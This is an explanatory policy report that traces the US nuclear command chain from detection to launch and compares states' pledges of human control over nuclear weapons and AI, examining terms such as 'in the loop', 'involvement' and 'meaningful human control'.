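# What Pledges of Human Control over Nuclear Weapons Leave Uncovered

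## How a nuclear launch decision is made, from sensor to order

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and since 2022 several of them have promised that humans, not artificial intelligence, will control the use of those weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a nuclear decision. In November 2024, the United States and China affirmed human control over the decision itself. The two pledges differ considerably because much happens before and after the decision. A president who orders a nuclear strike acts on information that sensors, computers and military staff have already filtered, and usually picks from plans that other people wrote long before.

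Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits orders. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the official US handbook, lists its five functions as situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. These include hardened satellites and telephones.

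Outsiders know the American system best. It is easiest to explain through a single case, in which satellite data indicate that missiles are rising from Russia, apparently towards the United States.

### From detection to the president

US infrared satellites detect the heat plume of a large rocket engine almost at once. According to *All the King's Weapons*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, ground stations process the satellite data and forward it to North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Later, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts track the missiles in mid-flight, and the centres use those tracks to estimate where the missiles came from and where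 they will land.

After early warning comes attack assessment, the harder job of judging whether the warning is real, who launched, at what targets and on what scale. According to the Department of Defense, staff combine sensor data with intelligence, then check "automated displays" against voice calls to the sensor sites. They look for two independent sources that rely on different physics, typically infrared and radar. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, adds that human analysts weigh the international situation, so the same signal counts for more in a crisis than in a calm week. For an attack on North America, the commander of NORAD then judges whether the data are valid. The president receives the commander's degree of confidence, which depends on an extensive system of sensors and computers.

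Officials join the emergency conference from the bottom up, and most warnings never get as far as the president. In a massive surprise attack the duty officers would bring the president in immediately. The talk at this stage is about what is happening and how to respond. When the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon command centre opens a second, more formal call, the nuclear decision conference, whose business is to select, communicate and authenticate an order. The advisers may not all be there. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, some involving North Korean missiles, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them checked in, which left the president alone with the head of STRATCOM. (Bruce Blair was a former missile launch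 officer and for decades the best-known critic of this system.)

### The options and the order

In a crisis, the president chooses from options that other people have already prepared. These options are in the "black book", inside the briefcase that a military aide carries. A former aide to President Clinton compared the simplified list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The options come from a long process that starts with the president's own written guidance. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn that guidance into more detailed instructions, planners match weapons to targets, and lawyers review the results. STRATCOM keeps updating the plans as targets appear or disappear.

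The president can also wait or ask for a new option. Planners can build one with a few weapons fairly quickly, but Knight-Boyle found that a large strike with new objectives would take more time than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers must still review it. Blair estimates that a preplanned option takes minutes and a new one takes hours or days. Time pressure therefore pushes the president toward the preplanned options.

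Authorization is the order to use nuclear weapons, given by the person with legal authority to do so. In the United States, only the president has that authority. According to a separate Congressional Research Service note on launch authority, the president needs no one's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, although officers must refuse an illegal one. The president proves their identity to the command centre with codes on a card that officials call the "biscuit", which cannot itself launch weapons.

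Execution covers every step that turns the authorized order into a strike. According to Blair, some of this work starts before the president has chosen, as staff in the Pentagon war room listen to the conference and begin preparing the launch order based on where the conversation is heading. The finished message is about 150 characters long and goes straight to the crews. It specifies the war plan and the time to fire, and includes codes that unlock the weapons and others that prove the message is genuine.

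The crews open safes and compare the codes with their own sealed copies. If the two match, they take the order to be the president's, though the Pentagon and its alternate command centres hold all of those codes and the president holds none. A match establishes that the message came from a proper command centre, but not that the president meant it or that the attack which prompted it was real.

Five two-person crews oversee each squadron of 50 silo-based missiles. They enter the strike plan's number into their launch computers and turn their keys together at the set time. Two crews are enough to launch the missiles, even if the other three refuse. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. The submarine moves to launch depth, about 150 feet, the crew spins up the missiles' gyroscopes, and the missiles launch one at a time, 15 seconds apart. Blair adds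 that if the order arrived with no earlier rise in alert, the submarine would first surface to confirm it.

The official US definition of NC3 also includes the "termination" of nuclear operations, and General Anthony Cotton, as commander of STRATCOM, listed "know when to stop" among its three basic jobs, in remarks quoted in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). In practice, an order to stop can halt only weapons that have not yet been launched and bombers, which take about eight hours to get near their targets. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight. Blair thought that a STRATCOM order cancelling a launch already under way would almost certainly arrive too late.

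### The clock, and launch under attack

The table compares published estimates of the enemy missile's flight time with estimates of how long the American response takes. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, provides figures as a further check.

| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a land-based missile from Russia | about 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
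| Flight of a missile from a submarine near the US coast | about 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Radar detection of a land-based missile | about 10 minutes after launch | Knight-Boyle |
| First assessment by the warning crews | within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports | Blair |
| Briefing of the president on options | as little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| President's decision | under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
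| | 6 minutes or less in some cases | Blair |
| | 12 minutes at most | Brown and Lewis |
| Formatting and sending the order | about 1 minute | Knight-Boyle |
| | a couple of minutes | Blair |
| Launch of US silo missiles | 2 minutes after the crews receive the order | Knight-Boyle |
| | under 5 minutes after the president gives it | Blair |
| Launch of US submarine missiles | 12 minutes | Brown and Lewis |
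| | about 15 minutes | Blair |

These numbers agree rather well, but they are not fully independent, and nobody outside the system has timed the actual process. Knight-Boyle takes the two minutes for silo missiles from Blair. Brown and Lewis take their twelve-minute ceiling for the president from a 2012 report by Global Zero, the disarmament movement that Blair co-founded.

By a rough estimate, ten minutes of the half-hour will have passed if commanders wait for radar. Sending the order and firing the silo missiles takes up to five minutes at the end. That leaves about fifteen minutes to assess the attack, convene the conference, brief the president and decide. If the missiles came from a nearby submarine, everything from first detection to final decision would have to fit into about ten minutes.

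The sum assumes that the United States wants to launch its silo missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. This is called launch under attack, though many writers also call it launch on warning. NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* (2016) defines it as the option to fire US land-based missiles after enemy missiles have taken off but before they strike. The option exists because silos can't move, whereas submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off and turn back. A president who is content to answer with submarines can wait hours or days to learn what happened, but one who wants to use the silo missiles has to decide before the warheads land, and perhaps before radars have confirmed what the satellites reported. Fear of losing the command system creates the same pressure to decide early.

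Analysts disagree about how much pressure this puts on a president. Blair described the response to an apparent attack as the "rote enactment of a prepared script", and quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that in practice the military had built a process that pushed presidents "invariably" towards launching before the first warheads landed. Chambers and colleagues reject this description. They say that officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses, that a launch is possible but not the default, and that the military has rewritten its conference scripts to sound less like an interrogation. They would keep the option of a prompt launch, because an enemy who can't be sure of destroying the missiles on the ground has less reason to attack.

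Chambers and colleagues disagree with Blair partly because they are considering the whole range of nuclear crises, including slow ones, while Blair was writing about fast ones. They too concede that in a fast crisis the president would have a limited number of minutes, and that the conference system is built to let a president decide quickly, but they think such a crisis is extremely unlikely.

Guidance from 2013 told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its planning while keeping the option. Erin Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration's 2022 policies confirmed that presidents need not rely on it. Yet the National Security Archive (2019) observed that the alert status of the Minuteman missile force did not change when the Cold War ended. The policy may shift again, as the Trump administration's nuclear strategy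 review was still forthcoming in August 2026, when the Arms Control Association published *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

### Automation and machine learning

Machines have done part of this work for decades. Satellites send their data to the ground automatically, and software generates the warning displays. A machine at the National Security Agency produces the president's code each day. Silo missiles store their wartime targets in memory, which Blair says makes aiming them as easy as changing television channels.

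This is ordinary automation, in which a machine applies rules that engineers wrote. It can fail badly, but investigators can usually trace the failure to a part or a line of code, as they did with the faulty chip that caused a false alarm in the United States in 1980.

In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, engineers supply examples instead of writing a rule, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting program may work very well even though no one can explain why it gave a particular answer. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) identifies this opacity and a shortage of examples as two problems that matter especially for nuclear command. There have been few nuclear crises, so a system meant to recognise or advise on one has little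 to learn from. Corrupted training data could also skew the system's advice in ways that the opacity would hide.

Whether a human controls a launch does not depend on whether the system uses hand-written rules or a neural network. A rule that fired missiles whenever two sensors agreed would remove the human from the decision as completely as any neural network could.

It is uncertain how much machine learning US nuclear command already contains. Dumbacher, who worked on the 2024 US–China commitment while in government, writes that most of the current upgrades replace analog equipment with digital and don't necessarily add machine learning. She names nuclear planning, the merging of intelligence data and early warning as the likely exceptions. Saltini and colleagues expect AI mainly in warning and decision support, and think it highly likely that integration has begun. Both accounts place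 the technology early in the chain, well before the president gives an order. Some of Saltini and colleagues' evidence is weak. They cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, which is research and model testing rather than work in the warning centres. General Cotton's 2025 statement to Congress, which called AI "central" to modernizing NC3, is better evidence of intent. He also said that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

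### Other states, other chains

Some nuclear-armed states have a different chain, and some use "NC3" to mean something different. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American term also includes planning and decision-making. An American and a Chinese official who both promised human control of "NC3" could therefore be promising different things. India has a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister and supported by an Executive Council. Pakistan's National Command Authority is also under its prime minister, while a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, handles nuclear matters. A promise about "the President's" decision does not clearly cover a decision made by a council.

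Governments also have not said which steps in the launch process their promises cover. Su and colleagues found broad agreement that humans must keep control of nuclear decisions, and no clear definition of the actions that must stay under human oversight. The president's authorization is the obvious candidate, but the promises might also cover the NORAD commander's assessment and the list of options, which shape that decision, and the crews' checks and any order to stop, which come after it.

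## What the pledges say, text by text

No government has published a list of the steps its pledge covers, so the best evidence is the wording. Each pledge has a standard, which is how much human involvement the government requires, and a scope, which is the set of acts or systems the requirement applies to. A promise that a human will personally approve every launch order has a demanding standard but a narrow scope, while a promise of general human oversight over everything nuclear has a loose standard and a very broad scope. Press accounts tend to merge standard and scope into the phrase "human control of nuclear weapons", which makes the pledges look more alike than they are.

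Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some statement on human control over nuclear weapons, but none of the texts cited here is a treaty. Israel and North Korea are missing from the Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. Most of the wording in the table comes from that factsheet. The joint wording of France, the United Kingdom and the United States comes from their *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). The U.S. Code has the full text of section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025. REAIM (2024) is the "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

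| Text | Standard | Scope | Qualifiers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI, January 2021 | "only human beings" | "authorize employment of nuclear weapons" | none | advice to the government |
| UK Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 | "human political control" | "our nuclear weapons" | "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems"; "at all times" | national policy |
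| Three-power formula, July 2022 | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "Consistent with long-standing policy" | working paper for a treaty conference |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | a human "in the loop" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use | "in all cases" | executive policy, which a later president can replace |
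| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | as in the three-power formula | as in the three-power formula | "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" | non-binding summit text |
| US–China formula, November 2024 | "human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | none | affirmation by two leaders at a meeting |
| Section 1638(b), December 2024 | "positive human actions" | "execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use | "should not compromise"; AI only | statute, as a statement of policy |
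| Pakistan's reply to UN resolution 79/239 | "meaningful human control" | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | "a principle Pakistan supports" | submission to the United Nations |
| China's arms control white paper, November 2025 | "human control"; humans take "ultimate responsibility" | "all relevant weapons systems" | "to prevent unauthorized actions" | national policy |
| India at the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "human control" | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | none | official's speech |
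| US report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference | a human "in the loop" | "informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" nuclear use | "in all cases" | national report |
| Russian report to the same conference | human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" | "the field of nuclear weapons" | "on an ongoing basis"; includes "strict oversight" by top leaders | national report |
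| French report to the same conference | refers back to the three-power formula | as in the three-power formula | under a heading on control and "decision of use" | national report |

(The NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every few years to review it.)

The factsheet's quotations are short, which is a problem when an argument depends on a missing word. The association's extract from section 1638 leaves out two of the three things Congress named. Its extract from the Nuclear Posture Review lacks "in all cases", a phrase that Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks attributed to the Review in November 2023, in remarks quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. The extracts from China, India and Pakistan are even shorter, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on what they leave out.

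### Pledges about the decision itself

The oldest wording is also one of the narrowest. In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". On its face, the word "authorize" covers only the president's order and nothing else in the chain.

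Presidents Biden and Xi made a similar commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when both endorsed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MPR News, in *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), reported that China had never made this statement before. The wording refers to a single decision and lists no actions. That decision is one act within nuclear command-and-control systems, and the Biden administration had apparently hoped for a broader commitment. According to Lawfare, press reports before the two leaders' previous summit, in November 2023, said the United States was seeking an agreement to keep autonomy out of those systems, but that summit did not even produce formal talks on the subject.

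That is the English wording. Chinese and American officials already use "NC3" in different senses, so they may also differ on what "control" and "decision" cover. The formula at least avoids the term "NC3".

India's pledge is worded much like the joint one by the United States and China but, taken literally, covers more. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. He did not limit this to decisions about use, so the phrase also includes decisions to raise the alert level, move warheads out of storage or build more of them. But this was one clause in a speech, and the Indian government may not have weighed its wording as lawyers would weigh a treaty's.

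Pakistan's statement uses the most demanding adjective in the table, "meaningful", but makes perhaps the weakest commitment. Pakistan said that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use, supported that principle, and urged "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. No other pledge in the table uses the word "meaningful", so Pakistan credited other governments with a stricter standard than they had adopted. It also did not say "we will". In the language of the NPT, the "nuclear-weapon states" are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, and Pakistan is outside the treaty. The statement could therefore be read as asking five other countries to control their weapons while promising nothing about Pakistan's own, though that reading is probably too harsh, because Pakistan also endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, which has no such gap.

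### Pledges about the steps around the decision

The three-power formula is much wider. It covers "critical" actions, both those that inform a decision and those that execute it. Britain, France and the United States included it in a working paper dated 29 July 2022, in a list of risk-reduction measures that the NPT Review Conference might endorse. The conference opened three days later and ended without a consensus document, so the wider membership never adopted the list.

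One neighbouring item concerns procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". In another, the three governments promise to keep the weapons safe, secure and "under persistent positive control" to prevent accidents and unauthorized detonations. They therefore treated time to think and physical control of the weapons as separate from human control of the actions around a decision.

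The paper doesn't mention AI, although people now cite it as a pledge about AI. That omission makes the promise broader, because it covers ordinary automation as well as machine learning in any critical action. Section 1638 covers only "artificial intelligence efforts", so anyone who wanted to avoid it could argue that a given piece of automation isn't AI.

The formula opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy", which suggests that the three governments did not think they were changing anything. If so, they must have believed that the automation already in their warning and launch systems in 2022 complied. This gives reason to doubt that any of the three would remove an existing system because of the formula, though it doesn't settle what the words permit.

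Three months later, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, which set out its nuclear policy, repeated most of this with two changes. It replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", meaning roughly that the system cannot complete the action without a person's input. It also replaced "sovereign decisions" with decisions by the president to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so the American text explicitly covers stopping a nuclear operation. The three-power text covers this only if an order to stop counts as a decision "concerning" nuclear employment, which seems a fair reading.

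#### Section 1638

Congress adopted different wording in December 2024. Section 1638(b) makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions the functioning of weapons systems, the "validation of communications from command authorities", and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The validation clause fits the step in which missile crews compare an incoming message with their sealed codes, and the clause about human actions fits the turning of keys.

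Congress left out the steps that inform the decision. The principle about human action applies only to "execution", and warning sensors, attack assessment and the drafting of options all come before a decision to execute. The text would cover them only if someone stretched "nuclear safeguards" or the functioning of "weapons systems" to include them.

The executive branch's pledge refers to "informing and executing", but Congress kept only the second half. Secondary accounts obscure this difference. *Nuclear command and control*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes Congress as enacting "this same language". The sentence Congress enacted is also badly constructed. Its grammar makes the principle of human action one of the ways AI might compromise safeguards, when Congress surely meant it as one of the things to protect. The Arms Control Association's shortened quotation silently corrects this.

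Section 1638 is the only pledge in the table that a legislature passed as law, but it is a statement of policy that says "should not", not a prohibition. A 2017 provision printed near it in the U.S. Code shows how Congress writes a ban in this area. Under that provision, the Secretary of Defense "may not procure or obtain" equipment for nuclear command that depends on telecommunications gear from the Chinese companies Huawei or ZTE. The Secretary had to certify to Congress whether any such gear was already in use, and can waive the ban only case by case and for a single year. Section 1638(b) has no comparable ban, certification requirement or limit on waivers.

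The association's factsheet lists no later act of Congress on the subject. That is weak evidence that none exists, since one clause in a long defense bill is easy to overlook.

#### American restatements, October 2025 to May 2026

The Trump administration has kept the pledge, though the wording keeps changing. On 21 October 2025 a US delegate told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the country remained committed to keeping a human in the loop, and repeated the Posture Review's scope in full. The delegate then said the United States stood by its promise with Britain and France to maintain "human control" for all critical actions, but dropped the words "and involvement".

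The two words are missing from both the United Nations (2025) record of that meeting and the version that the US mission in Geneva published, which the wiki quotes. The UN record is an automatic transcript with plenty of errors, but the mission's version suggests that the omission was probably in the delegate's script. Ten days later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States used the full phrase in their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), reiterating their "long-standing commitment to maintain human control and involvement" while declining to support the draft that became General Assembly resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command. The committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The omission looks like a slip, since a government that had decided to give up "involvement" would hardly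 have signed the joint statement.

In February 2026 a senior defense official gave The Washington Post a narrower version of the pledge. The official said that Pentagon policy kept a human in the loop for "all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons" and that nobody was considering a policy that would hand this decision to AI. This version covers only the decision, which is close to what Biden and Xi affirmed. A press statement does not repeal a Posture Review, but this one suggests that some officials think the pledge is about the decision and regard the rest as detail.

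The national report of May 2026 is a more formal document. It restores "informing and executing" but omits "all actions critical to". "Critical" set a threshold, so that minor clerical or technical steps could go ahead without a human. Without that word, the pledge might extend to anything that informs the president. "All actions" applied the requirement to every step above the threshold. Without that phrase, one officer somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough to say that a human was in the loop "for informing" the decision. The 2026 wording therefore arguably covers more steps but requires less human involvement in them. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of existing policy, which is probably how the administration meant it. "In all cases" is not new either, given Hicks's remarks of 2023.

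In its own report for the 2026 conference, France simply referred back to the 2022 commitment. The reference appears under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use", which does not mention informing decisions, but the heading does not narrow the commitment itself.

### Pledges about the weapons, or about everything nuclear

In June 2022, a few weeks before the three-power paper, Britain promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy that "human political control of our nuclear weapons" would continue at all times. This pledge covers control of the weapons and does not mention decisions or actions. "Political" adds a condition found in no other pledge, since it seems to mean control by elected leaders and not just by military personnel. The promise applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which leaves room for AI in those systems. Britain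 therefore has two pledges with different scopes, and has not publicly indicated which prevails if they conflict.

China's white paper of November 2025 also concerns hardware. Humans must take "ultimate responsibility", and "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. The clause as the association quotes it doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and someone has to decide which systems are "relevant". A missile is a weapons system, but an early-warning satellite or a program that ranks targets is not obviously one. The stated purpose, "to prevent unauthorized actions", fits a launch that nobody ordered better than one that a leader orders on bad advice. The white paper may add something to what Xi affirmed in Lima, because control of a weapons system continues after the decision to use it, but it doesn't clearly add anything about the steps before that decision.

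Russia's report for the 2026 conference has the widest scope of any text in the table, "the field of nuclear weapons", and one of the vaguest standards. Russia says that human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role" in this field, with oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. Humans can play a decisive role without being involved at every step. The sentence is in the present tense and describes existing practice, whereas most of the other texts make promises about the future. The English is an unofficial machine translation, so it is not reliable enough to support fine distinctions between "involvement", "judgment" and "control".

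By Russia's own argument, nobody can be sure what its pledge means. In December 2024, replying to the United Nations about military AI, Russia objected to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "forms and degree of human involvement" into international agreements because, it said, international law does not define them clearly. In October 2025 its delegate told the First Committee that states had no shared understanding of AI or of human control, and that declarations without an agreed vocabulary would be "speculative in nature", according to the United Nations transcript. Russia has not contradicted itself, since its pledge appears in a national report, which is not an international agreement.

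### The summits, and a sentence that came and went

The United States tried early on to spread the three-power formula to other countries. In February 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's senior arms control official, presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text for any state to endorse. It contained a statement based on the formula, but the version the United States released that November left the statement out.

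Jenkins publicly confirmed the deletion on 13 November. She said that many states had welcomed the statement, but that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion", so the United States removed the statement to keep it from becoming a "stumbling block". Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) gives the same explanation and reports that 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration by then. It is not known which governments objected. The deletion did not affect the three powers' own pledge, which never depended on the declaration.

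In September 2024, the Blueprint for Action repeated the three-power formula nearly word for word. The paragraph containing it also deals with AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, so there the formula is clearly about AI. The wording is weaker, however, because the three governments had written "we will maintain", while the Blueprint invites states and others to stress that maintaining human control is "especially crucial". About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, most of which have no nuclear weapons. They also attached the proviso about a world free of nuclear weapons, presumably because some of them did not want to seem to accept such weapons as long as a human is in charge. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. China did not, as AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reported, but it joined the United States in the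 Lima affirmation two months later.

AFP's report also shows how the wording gets distorted on its way to the public. It quoted the Blueprint as calling for human control and involvement "for all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment". The ellipsis replaces "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". A reader of this version would think the pledge covered every action connected with nuclear use, with no threshold. Officials have overstated the pledges too. In May 2024, The Japan Times (2024) reported that Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons, as had France and Britain. None of the three had put anything so sweeping in writing. Dean was urging China and Russia to make a similar statement, but China's affirmation that November was far narrower than the commitment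 he described.

The next summit in the series met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its "Pathways to Action", REAIM (2026), has no sentence on nuclear weapons. The closest is a general line that AI tools which advise on decisions should "support, not replace" human judgement, with the degree of human involvement depending on context. That line is relevant to software that drafts military options, which the Blueprint's nuclear sentence covers only through the word "informing". The drafters described the new text as building on the Blueprint, so they did not withdraw the nuclear sentence, though they did not repeat it.

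The A Coruña declaration also drew less support than the documents from the first two summits, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the summit. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France and Pakistan but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

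## What "in the loop", "control" and "involvement" ask of the human

None of the pledges defines the human's role. "In the loop", the phrase in the Nuclear Posture Review, comes from an older debate about weapons that choose their own targets. According to the Arms Control Association, a weapon has a human in the loop when a person must select and authorize each specific target. The association traces this definition to the US Department of Defense in 2012.

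The tracing is doubtful, because neither the association's quotation nor the phrase "in the loop" appears in the Department of Defense's policy of that year, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive does define a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which engages only targets that a human operator has selected, and a "human-supervised autonomous" weapon, which selects its own targets while a human can step in and stop it. Most writers call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a typical definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that choose and attack targets while a person supervises and can overrule them.

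The department revised the directive in 2023 and again left the phrase out. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, says the omission was deliberate this time (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). So the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons, a phrase that its weapons policy avoids.

### One engagement, many decisions

A guided weapon has one engagement cycle, in which it finds a target, someone selects it and the weapon strikes. The 2012 definition has a person select the target and lets software do almost everything else. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank them, time the shot and guide itself to the target.

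Nuclear command involves a series of steps rather than a single decision. An officer judges a warning, staff assess the attack, planners rank options, a president chooses and crews check the order. The phrase "in the loop" applies whether a person is involved at every one of these steps or at only one.

The definition also fits nuclear weapons badly because planners choose most nuclear targets long before any war. Suppose a computer could launch missiles at those targets whenever its sensors reported an attack. A human would have selected every target, and the directive lets software handle the "timing of when to fire", so on a literal reading this machine might count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon would surely reject that reading, and could point out that the directive defines target selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged", whereas a plan establishes only that it might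 be. Even so, the definition is mainly about who or what gets attacked, while the bigger question with nuclear weapons is whether to attack at all.

Horowitz thinks the phrase "in the loop" misleads people even about ordinary weapons, because it implies that someone watches continuously. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. When more missiles arrive than a person can track, the operator switches the gun to automatic. A commander has authorized the defence and an operator has chosen the mode, but nobody approves each shot. Horowitz would call this human judgement and drop talk of loops. He makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where he finds the phrase "awkward" but arguably justified, since it makes clear that leaders at the highest level decide on nuclear use. That is a good reason to use it for the president's order, but it doesn't help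 much in working out what a radar analyst must do to be "in the loop".

Some writers define "in the loop" more strictly. In *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, a system with a human in the loop needs human input "at every stage", as when a pilot explicitly authorizes each step of an attack. The Posture Review's phrase "all actions critical to informing and executing" is closer to this definition than to the 2012 model, though the Review doesn't define its terms either.

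### The other standard words

"Involvement" is the loosest word in the pledges. It has no official definition, and in ordinary English it means taking part, so a sergeant who reads a computer's conclusion aloud over the telephone is involved.

"Positive human action", from section 1638, requires a little more. "Positive" presumably rules out a process that goes ahead unless somebody objects. But the phrase concerns only whether a person acted, so a crew member who turns a key without knowing why still meets the requirement.

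"Oversight" means watching a process with some power to step in, so it is close to "on the loop". *Principles into Practice* also describes a looser arrangement, "over the loop", in which a person has strategic oversight but no detailed control.

"Control" has at least two very different meanings. US military doctrine treats command as the authority to tell someone what to do and control as the act of telling them, according to the glossary American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts (Brookings, 2024). In this sense, a president who gives an order through the proper channels is controlling the forces, even if the order is based on poor information. The same glossary defines the "controllability" of an AI system as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" how it makes decisions and what it produces. By that definition, few people control a neural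 network, because few can explain its output. None of the governments has said which meaning it intended.

"Judgement" also requires the human to be informed. The US directive's standard is "appropriate human judgment", which Horowitz explains as an informed human decision, made before force is used, that keeps someone accountable and the action lawful.

"Meaningful human control" is the most demanding term, at least as the Brookings glossary defines it. The definition requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must also know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure their actions are lawful. Finally, designers must have built and tested the weapon, and instructors must have trained the operators, so that control is effective. The glossary took this definition from a primer by Horowitz and Paul Scharre. Horowitz reports that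 the US government has consistently opposed the phrase, arguing that it implies closer supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive.

Even this definition does not mention the time needed for an informed decision or any explicit power to stop. A 2024 United Nations report on autonomous weapons, which Su and colleagues summarize, addresses part of this omission. According to the report, states thought that operators need enough information, room to exercise judgement, and the power to change a mission's objectives and to interrupt or switch off the system. That discussion was about conventional weapons, and nuclear-armed states have not said that it applies to their nuclear forces.

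### Does "control and involvement" mean both?

Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions" above their threshold. On the natural reading, every such action gets both, just as a promise of food and shelter for all refugees means both for each refugee. Requiring involvement as well as control would rule out control exercised only in advance or from a distance. For example, an engineer who writes a program's rules and can switch it off has a kind of control over it without taking part in what it does on a particular night.

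On the looser reading, some actions need human control and others only human involvement. Humans would control the president's order, for example, but only be involved in processing the warning data. This reading has some support, since the three governments evidently thought that their existing automation complied. If every action needed both control and involvement, they must have thought that the automatic handling of satellite data was not "critical".

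The strict reading is still the better one, because the sentence doesn't set different standards for different actions. When the United States restated the promise three months later, it also applied one standard, a human in the loop, to all the actions. The looser reading strains the grammar, though no agreed definition rules it out. But even the strict reading guarantees little if "control" means no more than giving or passing on an order. A government could then supply both control and involvement at every step with people who understand very little of the information they get from the machines.

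### Three invented cases

The words separate more clearly when applied to particular people.

- **The five-second officer.** A program reports a missile attack. The alert goes no further until a duty officer presses a key to confirm it. The officer presses the key after five seconds, without opening the sensor data.
- **The officer with a veto.** A program's assessment goes up the chain after one minute unless an officer stops it. The officer sees the conclusion and a countdown, but has no access to the data.
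- **The leader with a summary.** A head of government has full authority and ten minutes. Everything the leader knows about the attack comes from one page that a program wrote.

| Standard | Five-second officer | Officer with a veto | Leader with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | met | not met | met |
| On the loop | met | met | met |
| Positive human action | met | not met | met |
| Involvement | met | arguable | met |
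| Oversight | arguable | arguable | arguable |
| Control, as giving direction | met | arguable | met |
| Control, as understanding and managing the system | not met | not met | not met |
| Judgement, or meaningful human control | arguable | not met | arguable |

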